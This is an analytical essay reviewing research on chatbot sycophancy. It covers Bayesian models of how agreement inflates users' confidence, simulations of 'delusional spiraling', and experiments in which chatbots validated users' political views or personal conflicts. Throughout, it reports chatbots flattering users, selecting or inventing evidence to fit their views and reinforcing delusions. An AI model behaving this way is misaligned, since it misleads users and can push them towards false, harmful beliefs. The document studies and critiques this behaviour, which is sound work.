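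The philosopher Lucy Osler treats the delusion as distributed across the user and the chatbot, which avoids the problem of the chatbot's beliefs. Osler's 2026 paper *Hallucinating with AI* draws on theories of distributed cognition, in which thinking can be spread across a person and the tools they rely on. Someone with a poor memory who writes everything in a notebook remembers partly by using the notebook, even though the notebook has no beliefs. Similarly, a person who routinely uses a chatbot to think, remember and make sense of their life can come to have delusions with it. The chatbot may introduce an error, or sustain and elaborate a delusion the user already had.

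A notebook returns the user's words unchanged, like a chatbot that adds no confidence. A chatbot can change those words, and Osler points out that it also seems like another person who can agree or disagree. Users can therefore mistake part of their own thinking for a second opinion. Treating the chatbot as part of the user's thinking fits someone who consults it about everything better than someone who asks once about two missed meetings. It also has the odd implication that no outsider has persuaded the user, even if a company built the chatbot and can change it overnight.

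Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, think that user and chatbot share the form of a relationship. They present their account as an addition to that of Dohnány and colleagues, but they trace the problem to a different source. A chatbot's language implies someone who understands and remembers, and in their view no such person exists. They call this conflict between appearance and reality ontological dissonance. It arises even in dull exchanges. In one of their examples, a chatbot gets a calculation wrong and, when challenged, explains that it was lazy and overconfident, as if it had character flaws.

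Most people ignore the conflict and treat the chatbot as a tool. A lonely or distressed user may find this harder, because leaving the conversation feels like ending a relationship and staying means not thinking too much about what the chatbot is. Some users resolve the conflict by deciding that there is someone inside the chatbot whom the company is holding back. Brosnahan and Lipińska think this explains why reminders that a chatbot is only a machine often fail, since the user can take the reminder as further proof that the company is holding someone back.

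Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test it. It explains delusions about the chatbot better than a growing suspicion about colleagues, because a user can trust a chatbot's judgement about office politics without thinking it is conscious. Dohnány and colleagues cite one study, using a general knowledge task, in which a chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in people's beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did. To distinguish between the accounts, researchers could have a warm, personal chatbot and one that reads like a reference work agree with people in the same way. If people's confidence rose equally with both, the relationship would not be needed to explain the increase.

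### Whether anyone did the persuading

The rectangle comparison shows that we cannot divide a single gain between user and chatbot, but we can still ask how the gain would change if one of them behaved differently. In the toy loop, replacing the chatbot with one that only matches the user's confidence removes the entire 25-point gain. Replacing the user with one who moves a quarter of the way instead of half leaves a gain of 12.5 points.

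A conversation with a chatbot also leaves a better record than most human relationships do. Bhutani and Huremovic could not check decades of talk between a mother and daughter to see who first mentioned the crime, but researchers who study real delusional conversations can use the transcript to see who introduced each claim. Suppose the chatbot gives Reply 4, and the next day the user reports that their friend was quiet at lunch. The chatbot calls this confirmation, and within a week the user says they had long suspected the friend's betrayal. The belief that the friend is involved now looks like the user's own, but the transcript shows that it began with the chatbot.

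In the toy loop, Reply 1 adds nothing and Reply 2 adds confidence. Reply 3 adds a theory of how plotters behave, which can give the user a reason to notice the next meeting they are left out of. When the user reports that meeting, the chatbot has new evidence to agree with that the user might never have mentioned without the theory.

An exchange studied as a whole can still be called persuasion, depending on the definition. If any strengthening of a belief counts, the chatbot persuaded the user a little on every turn, and the user's replies made the next round of persuasion stronger. If persuasion requires an aim, the loop may have involved none. The user and the chatbot influence each other, but the two sides may not be equally able to stop the loop. A developer can reduce, for every user at once, how much confidence the chatbot adds, while a user who does not know that it adds any has little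 reason to discount it.

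## Why agreement can raise a user's confidence

A user can reasonably become more confident when a chatbot agrees with them. People learn much of what they know from others, and when a sensible, independent judge endorses someone's suspicion, that person has good reason to take it more seriously. The mathematics of belief updating shows how much their confidence should rise, and what mistake a user must make for empty agreement to have the same effect.

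### Agreement as evidence

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Our worried user is 70% sure of the plot, so the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Suppose the user takes the chatbot for an independent judge that is right 80% of the time. That judge would agree 80% of the time if there is a plot and 20% of the time if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 9.33, so the user should now be about 90% sure.

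If the chatbot would agree whether or not there was a plot, the ratio is 1 and the user should stay at 70%. The same reply can therefore justify different conclusions, depending on what the chatbot would have said if there had been no plot.

Real chatbots fall in between. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite tests by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Even if those models agreed with every correct belief, the ratio could be at most 1/0.637, or about 1.57, which would raise our user's confidence from 70% to 79%. The most agreeable family agreed with 95.1% of incorrect beliefs, so its agreement could justify a rise to only 71%.

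A chatbot is less able to judge events at the user's office than a question of general knowledge, because it has only the user's account of them. The user's 70% confidence already reflects the missed meetings and the curt email. A careful judge could help by telling the user whether those facts support 70%, but could not add any facts about the colleagues. So the user would be wrong to treat the chatbot as a well-placed witness, even if it never flattered anyone.

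Reply 2 can raise the user's confidence more than Reply 1 because it sounds surer. If the user assumes that a speaker who sees "hardly any doubt" is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19 and the user's confidence should rise to 98%. If the chatbot is emphatic because people like emphasis, its tone doesn't increase the ratio.

### Counting the same agreement many times

A small misjudgement grows if the user repeats it. Suppose one agreement from the chatbot justifies a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the chatbot agrees ten times over an evening. If the user treats each agreement as a separate signal, the ratios multiply to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the user's confidence rises above 99%. But the later agreements may only repeat the first, since the chatbot has received no new information. In that case, the ten agreements count as one signal and justify only about 78% confidence.

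Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested it by asking people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers produced estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the first estimate directly, then three reports that each averaged it with one of the others, so they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Working backwards to the original four estimates gives an average of 7.75, but simply averaging the numbers shown gives about 9.9, because the first computer's 12 is part of all four.

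The median participant in Enke and Zimmermann's main experiment scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Higher stakes barely changed the median (0.65), but in a simpler version of the task it was 0.00. People can evidently discount a repeated signal when the repetition is easy to see. A user might therefore find it easier to discount Reply 1, which repeats their own words, than Reply 3, which presents the same conclusion as an explanation of how plotters behave.

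A chatbot that agrees with a user is partly repeating the user's own opinion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model defers to a false belief because it gives the user's assertion too much weight as evidence. They found that the model still deferred when the user's approval was not at stake. If they are right, a chatbot told about a plot treats the user's claim as evidence of the plot, and the user then takes its agreement as a second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who make this kind of mistake by treating their own information and the AI's as independent, which is harmless only when the two do not overlap.

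### The limit on average gains

Someone who correctly understands a source cannot expect its reports to make them surer on average. Take the judge who is right 80% of the time. From the user's point of view, the chance that the judge will agree is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, and agreement would raise the user's confidence to 90.3%. There is a 38% chance of disagreement, which would lower it to 36.8%. The average is

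0.62 × 90.3% + 0.38 × 36.8% = 70%,

exactly where the user started. If the user could foresee being surer after the conversation, they would already have reason to be surer now.

This average covers everything the user thinks might happen. If there really is a plot, a good judge will probably make the user more confident, and rightly so. Across many users, average confidence stays at 70% only if 70% of such suspicions are true. If 40% were true, the same judge would lower it to about 60%.

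If a user mistakes a chatbot that always agrees for this judge, its agreement raises their confidence by 20 points every time. The user could in principle notice the mistake, because a judge of this quality should agree with ten separate suspicions in a row, each held at 70%, less than 1% of the time. An unbroken run of agreement is therefore good evidence that the chatbot is not such a judge, but a user who asks about only one suspicion will not have that evidence.

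The limit constrains beliefs more than actions. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if she is at least 50% sure. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt in 60% of cases, which leaves the judge exactly 50% sure, so she convicts. In the other 40%, she knows the defendant is innocent. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, but she convicts twice as often as she would after a fully revealing investigation, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed this one.

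The worried user, who would file a complaint only at 90% confidence, can be persuaded in the same way. A source that always agreed when there was a plot, and agreed about 26% of the time when there wasn't, would raise the user's confidence to 90% in 78% of cases. But this works only because the source sometimes disagrees, and to disagree at the right times it needs some information about the office. A chatbot that agrees with everyone cannot change the confidence of a user who understands that it does.

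### Evidence chosen to fit the user's view

Reply 3 offers a reason, so the user can weigh that reason as well as the chatbot's agreement. But the chatbot chose which reason to give, so the user can end up too sure even if every statement in the reply is true. Suppose the user had thought that missed meetings like these would happen 40% of the time if there were a plot and 20% if there weren't. Reply 3 convinces the user that plotters do this 80% of the time. The ratio between the two probabilities doubles from 2 to 4, and the user's confidence rises from 70% to 82%. A fuller answer would have added that busy managers forget invitations more often than people suppose. If that raised the 20% to 40%, the ratio would return to 2 and the user's confidence to 70%.

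In Batista and Griffiths's model of this process, a user sees initial evidence d₀, forms beliefs about its possible explanations and tells the chatbot one of them, h*. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and draw its next example from the world, so over many examples the user would approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example d₁ of the kind we would see if h* were true, and the user mistakes it for a new example from the world.

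They show that if users voice each explanation as often as they believe it, then averaged over users and examples,

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

Users as a group learn nothing, and their average belief in any explanation h does not change, because the sycophant produces each example exactly as often as they expected to see it. But a user who keeps returning to the same explanation keeps getting examples drawn from it and becomes steadily more confident in it, whether or not it is true.

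The assumption about what users voice is generous, because a person who is 70% sure of a plot does not usually argue for the colleagues' innocence 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the user always voices the plot, and that the chatbot's examples look suspicious 80% of the time when generated on the assumption of a plot and 20% of the time when generated on the assumption of innocence. On average, one example then raises the user's confidence from 70% to about 80%.

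To test the model, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to work it out with the help of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants saw a sequence, proposed a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot supplied the second and third sequences, choosing them in one of several ways.

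| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The researchers told a fifth version of the chatbot to praise participants and make them feel correct, without telling it how to choose sequences. With this version, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

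How the chatbot chooses its examples greatly affects what a participant can learn from them. Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers going up by two" when the true rule is "even numbers", and the numbers run from 2 to 20. Only 8 three-number sequences fit the guess, while 1,000 fit the true rule if order is free and numbers can repeat. If the chatbot drew at random from the sequences that fit the correct rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as probable under the participant's guess as under the true rule, so seeing it should make the participant much surer. If the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits the guess, the sequence gives no evidence about which rule is correct. A random sequence of even numbers would break the guess more than 99% of the time, which helps explain why confidence fell so far in the group that saw random sequences.

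The large differences in the experiment are convincing. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the uninstructed chatbot. More of them also left before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences), but this cannot explain the gap in confidence. Even if everyone missing from the random group had gone from 0 to 100 in confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 32 points.

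The evidence for some of the smaller comparisons is weaker. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences could be chance (p = 0.143). Batista and Griffiths call the uninstructed chatbot equivalent to the confirming one, but for discovery they allowed a margin of 11.9 percentage points, twice the discovery rate with the uninstructed chatbot. Participants also rated whichever rule they favoured at the time, so someone who replaced one guess with another could count as having become more confident. The scores therefore do not isolate belief amplification. Participants also had little at stake in a number puzzle, unlike the worried user, who could lose a job.

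### Spirals in an ideal reasoner

A longer conversation gives selection more time to work. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulate 100 rounds between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly, unlike the user in the toy loop, who just moved halfway towards the chatbot each time. The user starts at 50% on some yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round:

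1. The user voices one side, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the side the user voiced, inventing it if necessary.
4. The user updates, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

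The chatbot flatters the user in a fraction π of rounds and is impartial in the rest. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as the user reaching 99% confidence in the false answer. Spirals almost never happen without flattery, are significantly more common when π is 0.1, and affect half of all users when the chatbot always flatters. A chatbot that invents evidence at random causes fewer spirals because what it invents does not depend on the user's opinion.

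Each report multiplies the user's odds on the answer it supports by 1.5, so a user who starts at 50% reaches 99% confidence in the false answer once twelve more reports support it than oppose it. The result of one half comes from starting users at 50%. Under the same rules, if the chatbot always flattered, a user who started near 70% would reach 99% confidence in their original belief about nine times in ten, whether or not it was true.

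Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces spirals but does not eliminate them. When a user voices the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, and a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can report that piece. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false answer only 40% of the time. The 64% rate is even slightly higher than the 60% the user would expect if the false answer were true. So a user who is already nearly sure of a falsehood will tend to become surer, even though every report is accurate.

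In these simulations, the "ideal Bayesian" of the title reasons perfectly, but from a false assumption about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who knows the chatbot may flatter and estimates how often it does so during the conversation. With this user, spirals are much rarer. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with a highly sycophantic chatbot and found that the share of deluded users fell from roughly 45% to effectively zero once they were informed.

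Chandra and colleagues still find significantly more spirals among informed users than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, users can easily detect the flattery. But the effect has to be small, because users who understand a source are wrong at most once in every hundred times they reach 99% confidence. For users who start at 50%, this caps the chance of a catastrophic spiral at about 1%, averaged over the degrees of flattery they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small percentage of a billion users is still many people. That is a good reason for developers to care about the remaining spirals, but in this model nearly all of the danger comes from users who mistake a flatterer for an impartial source.

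Konigsberg's main result is that informed users still affect the people they talk to next, at 85% to 95% of the rate for naive users. They can do this without passing on delusions, because Konigsberg measures how far the next person's belief differs from what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who discounts a chatbot that constantly flatters them learns nothing from it, so their belief stays near 50% and they have less knowledge to pass on. Much of the measured effect may therefore come from missing knowledge, which is a real harm of sycophancy but is not persuasion.

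### Whether users misjudge chatbots

If validation works through inference, its effect depends on how users see the chatbot, and several studies suggest that users often misjudge it. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to comment on the advice they had received, 7% of those who used the sycophantic model described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who used the other model. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot and rated the two about equally reliable. Those who noticed a difference often attributed it to other features, such as formatting or tone. One participant, however, said that constant agreement made them take the answers "with a grain of salt".

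People may even rate a chatbot lower when its agreement would be stronger evidence that they are right. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave an objective version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Their ratings did not clearly distinguish an unmodified chatbot from either of two sycophantic ones. But none of these studies measured how often users think the chatbot would have agreed with them if they had been wrong, which is the most important quantity in the calculation.

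If agreement raises users' confidence because they misjudge the chatbot as objective, correcting that misjudgement should weaken the effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a permanent banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. It lowered people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A stronger warning about harm to relationships lowered that sense by 0.09.

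Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. They suggest that the influence may work through feelings, such as feeling understood, which the banners didn't change. If so, agreement can raise confidence in a way that no likelihood ratio describes. But the experiment is a weak test of the inferential account, because the warning barely changed what people thought of the source. A small change in perceived objectivity should produce a small change in confidence, and 0.08 is not much less than 0.11. The results are also compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 in people's sense of being right, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. A better test would show users the chatbot agreeing with the other side of their own quarrel, then measure their confidence again.

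To the extent that validation works through inference, it resembles false testimony. If a colleague falsely claims to have overheard the plot, she gives the user a reason to be surer. A user who believes her is mistaken about her but has made no error in logic. This fits poorly with accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, since the user becomes falsely confident by reasoning. It fits better with accounts that require only a faulty belief. The process also doesn't need a persuader. Chandra and colleagues point out that their chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either answer. If persuasion requires an aim, the chatbot persuades nobody, even when it raises a user's confidence from 50% to 99%.

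Because the strength of agreement as evidence depends on its source, training a chatbot to disagree with unfounded suspicions would make its agreement better evidence. A well-informed user should then grow more confident when the chatbot agrees, which complicates judging a chatbot by how much it changes people's confidence.

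## What experiments find when chatbots agree with users

Several experiments have tested whether people become surer of a belief after a chatbot agrees with it, and their results seem to conflict. Chatbots instructed to agree made people's political views more extreme and more certain. But ordinary chatbots, which also agree often, moved people away from their initial leanings. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers compared agreement with different things and measured different parts of a belief.

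### Chatbots instructed to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with a total of 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four groups: in one, the chatbot had instructions to validate the participant's view; in another, to question it; in a third, it had no special instructions; and in the control group, it talked about owning dogs and cats.

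Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while questioning ones did the opposite. The validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, a misjudgement that could lead them to treat empty agreement as evidence.

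These results are good evidence of belief amplification, but the effects are small. Four extra points would take the worried user from 70% to 74%, well short of the 90% at which they would file a complaint. Small shifts can still matter across many users, since some will already be close to that threshold.

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects in personal conflicts. The version of their paper published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the other, live experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. They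 then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the sycophantic group differed from the other group on these seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
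| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The percentages imply that, in the first experiment, average ratings of being in the right were about 3.3 after the critical reply and 5.4 after the endorsement. These averages fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint of 4. But the participants were judging a situation they had just read about, so the replies were helping to create a belief, not strengthening one they already held.

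The live chat is closer to the worried user's situation. The average ratings there were a little over 4 and a little over 5, which looks more like a difference in how strongly people held their view than a change of side. Cheng and colleagues had asked for ambiguous conflicts, where people's judgements could easily change. The lower willingness to apologise also supports the argument that a stronger belief can change what someone does, although the researchers measured only intentions, not whether anyone apologised.

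### Chatbots without special instructions

People mostly use chatbots that have no instructions to validate them. In the gun control experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make participants' views significantly more extreme, which surprised Rathje and colleagues.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested ordinary chatbots much more widely. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest in a fund or give to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

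The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned towards a higher answer and people who had leaned towards a lower one. A chat changes this gap by

β₁ − β₂,

where β₁ is how far it moves the choices of people leaning up, and β₂ is how far it moves the choices of people leaning down. A positive result means that the chat pushed the two groups apart. For the ordinary chatbot, the result was −0.113 − 0.103, or about −0.22 standard deviations. The gap without a chat was 1.03, so talking to the chatbot closed about a fifth of it.

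The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. It flattered participants, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. But the other 38% did not, and people are more likely to have overlooked reasons against their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore think the useful information outweighed the flattery. Participants also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer after talking to it.

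With the extra instruction, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the chatbot no longer brought choices closer together (the gap changed by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero). Sycophancy therefore left choices about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than they were with the ordinary chatbot, but it did not leave people more divided than if they had used no chatbot.

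Contrary to this result, 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. About 65% of these were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so that chatbot was not unusually balanced. None was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction.

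The result may not carry over to a suspicion about colleagues, because a chatbot knows much less about the user's office than about investing. The chats made participants' choices more alike on matters of preference as well as on questions with a correct answer. But Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when someone's identity or ego is at stake, which could easily be the case for a person who fears losing their job.

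### What a chatbot argues and how it manages the conversation

Frantzi and colleagues distinguish two aspects of a chatbot's replies. The semantic aspect is the content of a reply's argument and whether it strengthens or weakens the user's claim. The pragmatic aspect is how the reply manages the conversation, for example through praise, cautious wording or a change of subject. A chatbot might tell the worried user that they were perceptive to notice a pattern and that anyone would feel hurt, then add that managers often forget invitations. This reply is supportive in tone even though its argument weakens the user's suspicion.

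In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, three groups spoke with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes on average. The chatbot had no assigned position with one group, and with the other two it was instructed to maintain either that feminism has not gone far enough or that it has gone too far. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. All 616 participants answered the same question before and after, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

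Compared with the control group, opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when GPT-4o maintained that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it maintained the opposite. When it had no assigned position, opinions moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether each of the 452 conversations was sycophantic. A conversation counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, either by agreeing or by softening its disagreement until it had little force. By this standard, 98% of the conversations without an assigned position were sycophantic, as were about 87% in each of the other two groups.

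Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change (b = −0.05, p = 0.839). But participants rated the sycophantic conversations as more persuasive, felt the chatbot was more aligned with them, and were in a better mood afterward. Frantzi and colleagues call this a "conversational poker face", because the chatbot kept validating users and maintaining rapport even when it argued less well. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, for example, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed, compared with 91.7% of those who agreed.

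The study found no statistically significant effect of sycophancy on opinion change, but it could have missed one as large as the 0.37-point shift among people whose chatbot had no assigned position. If the three groups were about the same size, only around 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. With a standard error of 0.25, the data are compatible with effects from about −0.54 to +0.44 points.

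The researchers also observed sycophancy rather than assigning it at random, so they treat the result as descriptive rather than causal. Stubborn participants might have led GPT-4o to soften its disagreement and also been unlikely to change their minds, which could hide a real effect of sycophancy.

The coefficient of −0.05 measures only net movement along the scale, so if sycophancy moved one person from 8 to 9 and another from 2 to 1, the changes would cancel out. A better test is whether the effect of sycophancy depended on people's starting opinions. If sycophancy amplified opinions, the coefficient for this interaction would be positive. It was −0.13 (p = 0.154), so if anything, sycophancy was associated with movement towards the middle. This is only weak evidence against amplification because there were so few non-sycophantic conversations.

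The study also measured opinion with a single question and did not measure certainty, so it would have missed anyone who became more certain without changing their answer. That person might reasonably call the chatbot persuasive, so the higher ratings of persuasiveness may partly reflect this undetected effect. The ratings could also be higher simply because people think better of arguments from a chatbot they like.

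Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence about ordinary use. In the control group, two people who started six points apart on the scale would typically have stayed about six points apart, while the paper's estimates imply that a conversation without an assigned position would have narrowed the gap to about 5.4 points. Nearly all of these conversations were sycophantic, yet they brought opinions closer together, much as Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did with choices.

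Other experiments also suggest that a chatbot's arguments affect beliefs more than its tone does. In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested validating and questioning chatbots in versions that gave facts and versions that gave none. When the chatbots gave facts, the validating one left people with more extreme views than the questioning one, but Iyer reports no such difference when they gave none. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on validation. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the examples the chatbot chose also greatly affected what people learned.

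In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsing people's behaviour had a large effect on how right they felt, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting considerations predicted a chatbot's effect on choices better than agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor.

If this pattern holds for the worried user, Reply 3, which gives a reason, should strengthen the suspicion more than Reply 2 does. Reply 2 could still have an effect, because a chatbot can validate a belief with great confidence without offering facts, and none of these experiments varied confidence alone.

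### What the agreeing chatbot is compared with

A study that compares an agreeing chatbot with a challenging one cannot tell which of them changed people's beliefs. Let A, N and C be people's average confidence after talking to an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Then

A − C = (A − N) + (N − C).

In the gun control experiment, people who talked to the validating chatbot ended up about five points more extreme than people who talked to the questioning one, if both reported changes are relative to the control group. Nearly half of that difference came from the questioning chatbot making people less extreme, and the rest came from the validating chatbot making people more extreme.

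Cheng and colleagues cannot divide their results this way because they had no neutral or no-chat group. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the comparison chatbot as anti-sycophantic, so it may have made people doubt themselves. That doubt may explain some of the 1.03-point difference in the live chat.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included both comparisons. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group with no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers made the neutral version by using a second call to the model to remove validating language from its replies.

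People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on whether people thought they were better than average (d = 0.06). Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, had found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's views of themselves.

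Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate study of 1,099 people and their conflicts with others. After a single conversation, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no less willing to take that person's perspective. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons and measured different outcomes, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

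*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared an objective chatbot, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones in discussions of three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. Its 200 participants reported their opinion and their confidence separately. Average changes in confidence did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% with the ordinary one. The paper's overall test for such falls was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

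The table shows how the agreeing chatbot did against each comparison.

| Setting and outcome | Against a challenging or objective chatbot | Against a neutral or ordinary chatbot | Against no chat on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control: extremity | About 5 points higher | No direct comparison reported | 2.7 points higher |
| Real conflicts: sense of being right | 1.03 points higher out of 7 | Not tested | Not tested |
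| Personal advice: certainty after each chat | Higher | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Thirty decisions: gap between choices | Not tested | 0.18 standard deviations wider | No significant difference |
| Policy discussions: average confidence | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not tested |

Agreement has its clearest effects when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with one that challenges people. An ordinary chatbot is a poor neutral comparison because it already agrees a lot. The one in the policy study had agreed with users' stated views at least 72% of the time on three earlier tests, so making it more sycophantic might not make much difference. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot is a better comparison because they removed its validation, and people were still not significantly more certain after using the sycophantic chatbot than after using the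 neutral one.

The best comparison depends on the question. To decide whether a developer should make a chatbot less agreeable, we should compare it with the version the developer could release instead. To find out whether agreement itself strengthened the worried user's suspicion, we need to know what would have happened if that user had thought or written about it alone.

### Which part of the belief changes

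The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment drew people's choices closer together, but it also made people more certain of those choices. Their certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and by 0.12 on the others. The more sycophantic version increased certainty further but reduced errors less.

This is not belief amplification, because participants rated their certainty about their final choice, which might have moved away from their first leaning. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly change participants' confidence that their original side was right (−0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.18). Similarly, the worried user could go from 70% to 60% sure of the plot, but become much surer that 60% is about right. A researcher who asked only "How sure are you of your answer?" could mistake that added certainty for a stronger suspicion.

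People may also become surer just from discussing a topic. In the policy study, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbots. The study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so it could not show whether the chatbots caused the increase or whether thinking about the question and answering it twice would have been enough.

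Ratings of a chatbot can also be misleading, because people may not be good judges of how much it has influenced them. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people how much certainty the chatbot had provided, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next. The sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one (d = 0.39), yet in the three-week study people's own certainty did not differ significantly between the two. Similarly, Frantzi and colleagues' participants found sycophantic conversations more persuasive, but these did not change their opinions more than other conversations did.

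An agreeable chatbot can also do harm by leaving a false belief uncorrected. *Invisible Saboteurs* measured people's confidence in statements about the problems they were solving, before and after they used a chatbot. The less sycophantic of two versions turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. This could be because the more sycophantic one strengthened people's errors or because it failed to correct them. The evidence is also limited because all 576 ratings came from only 24 people.

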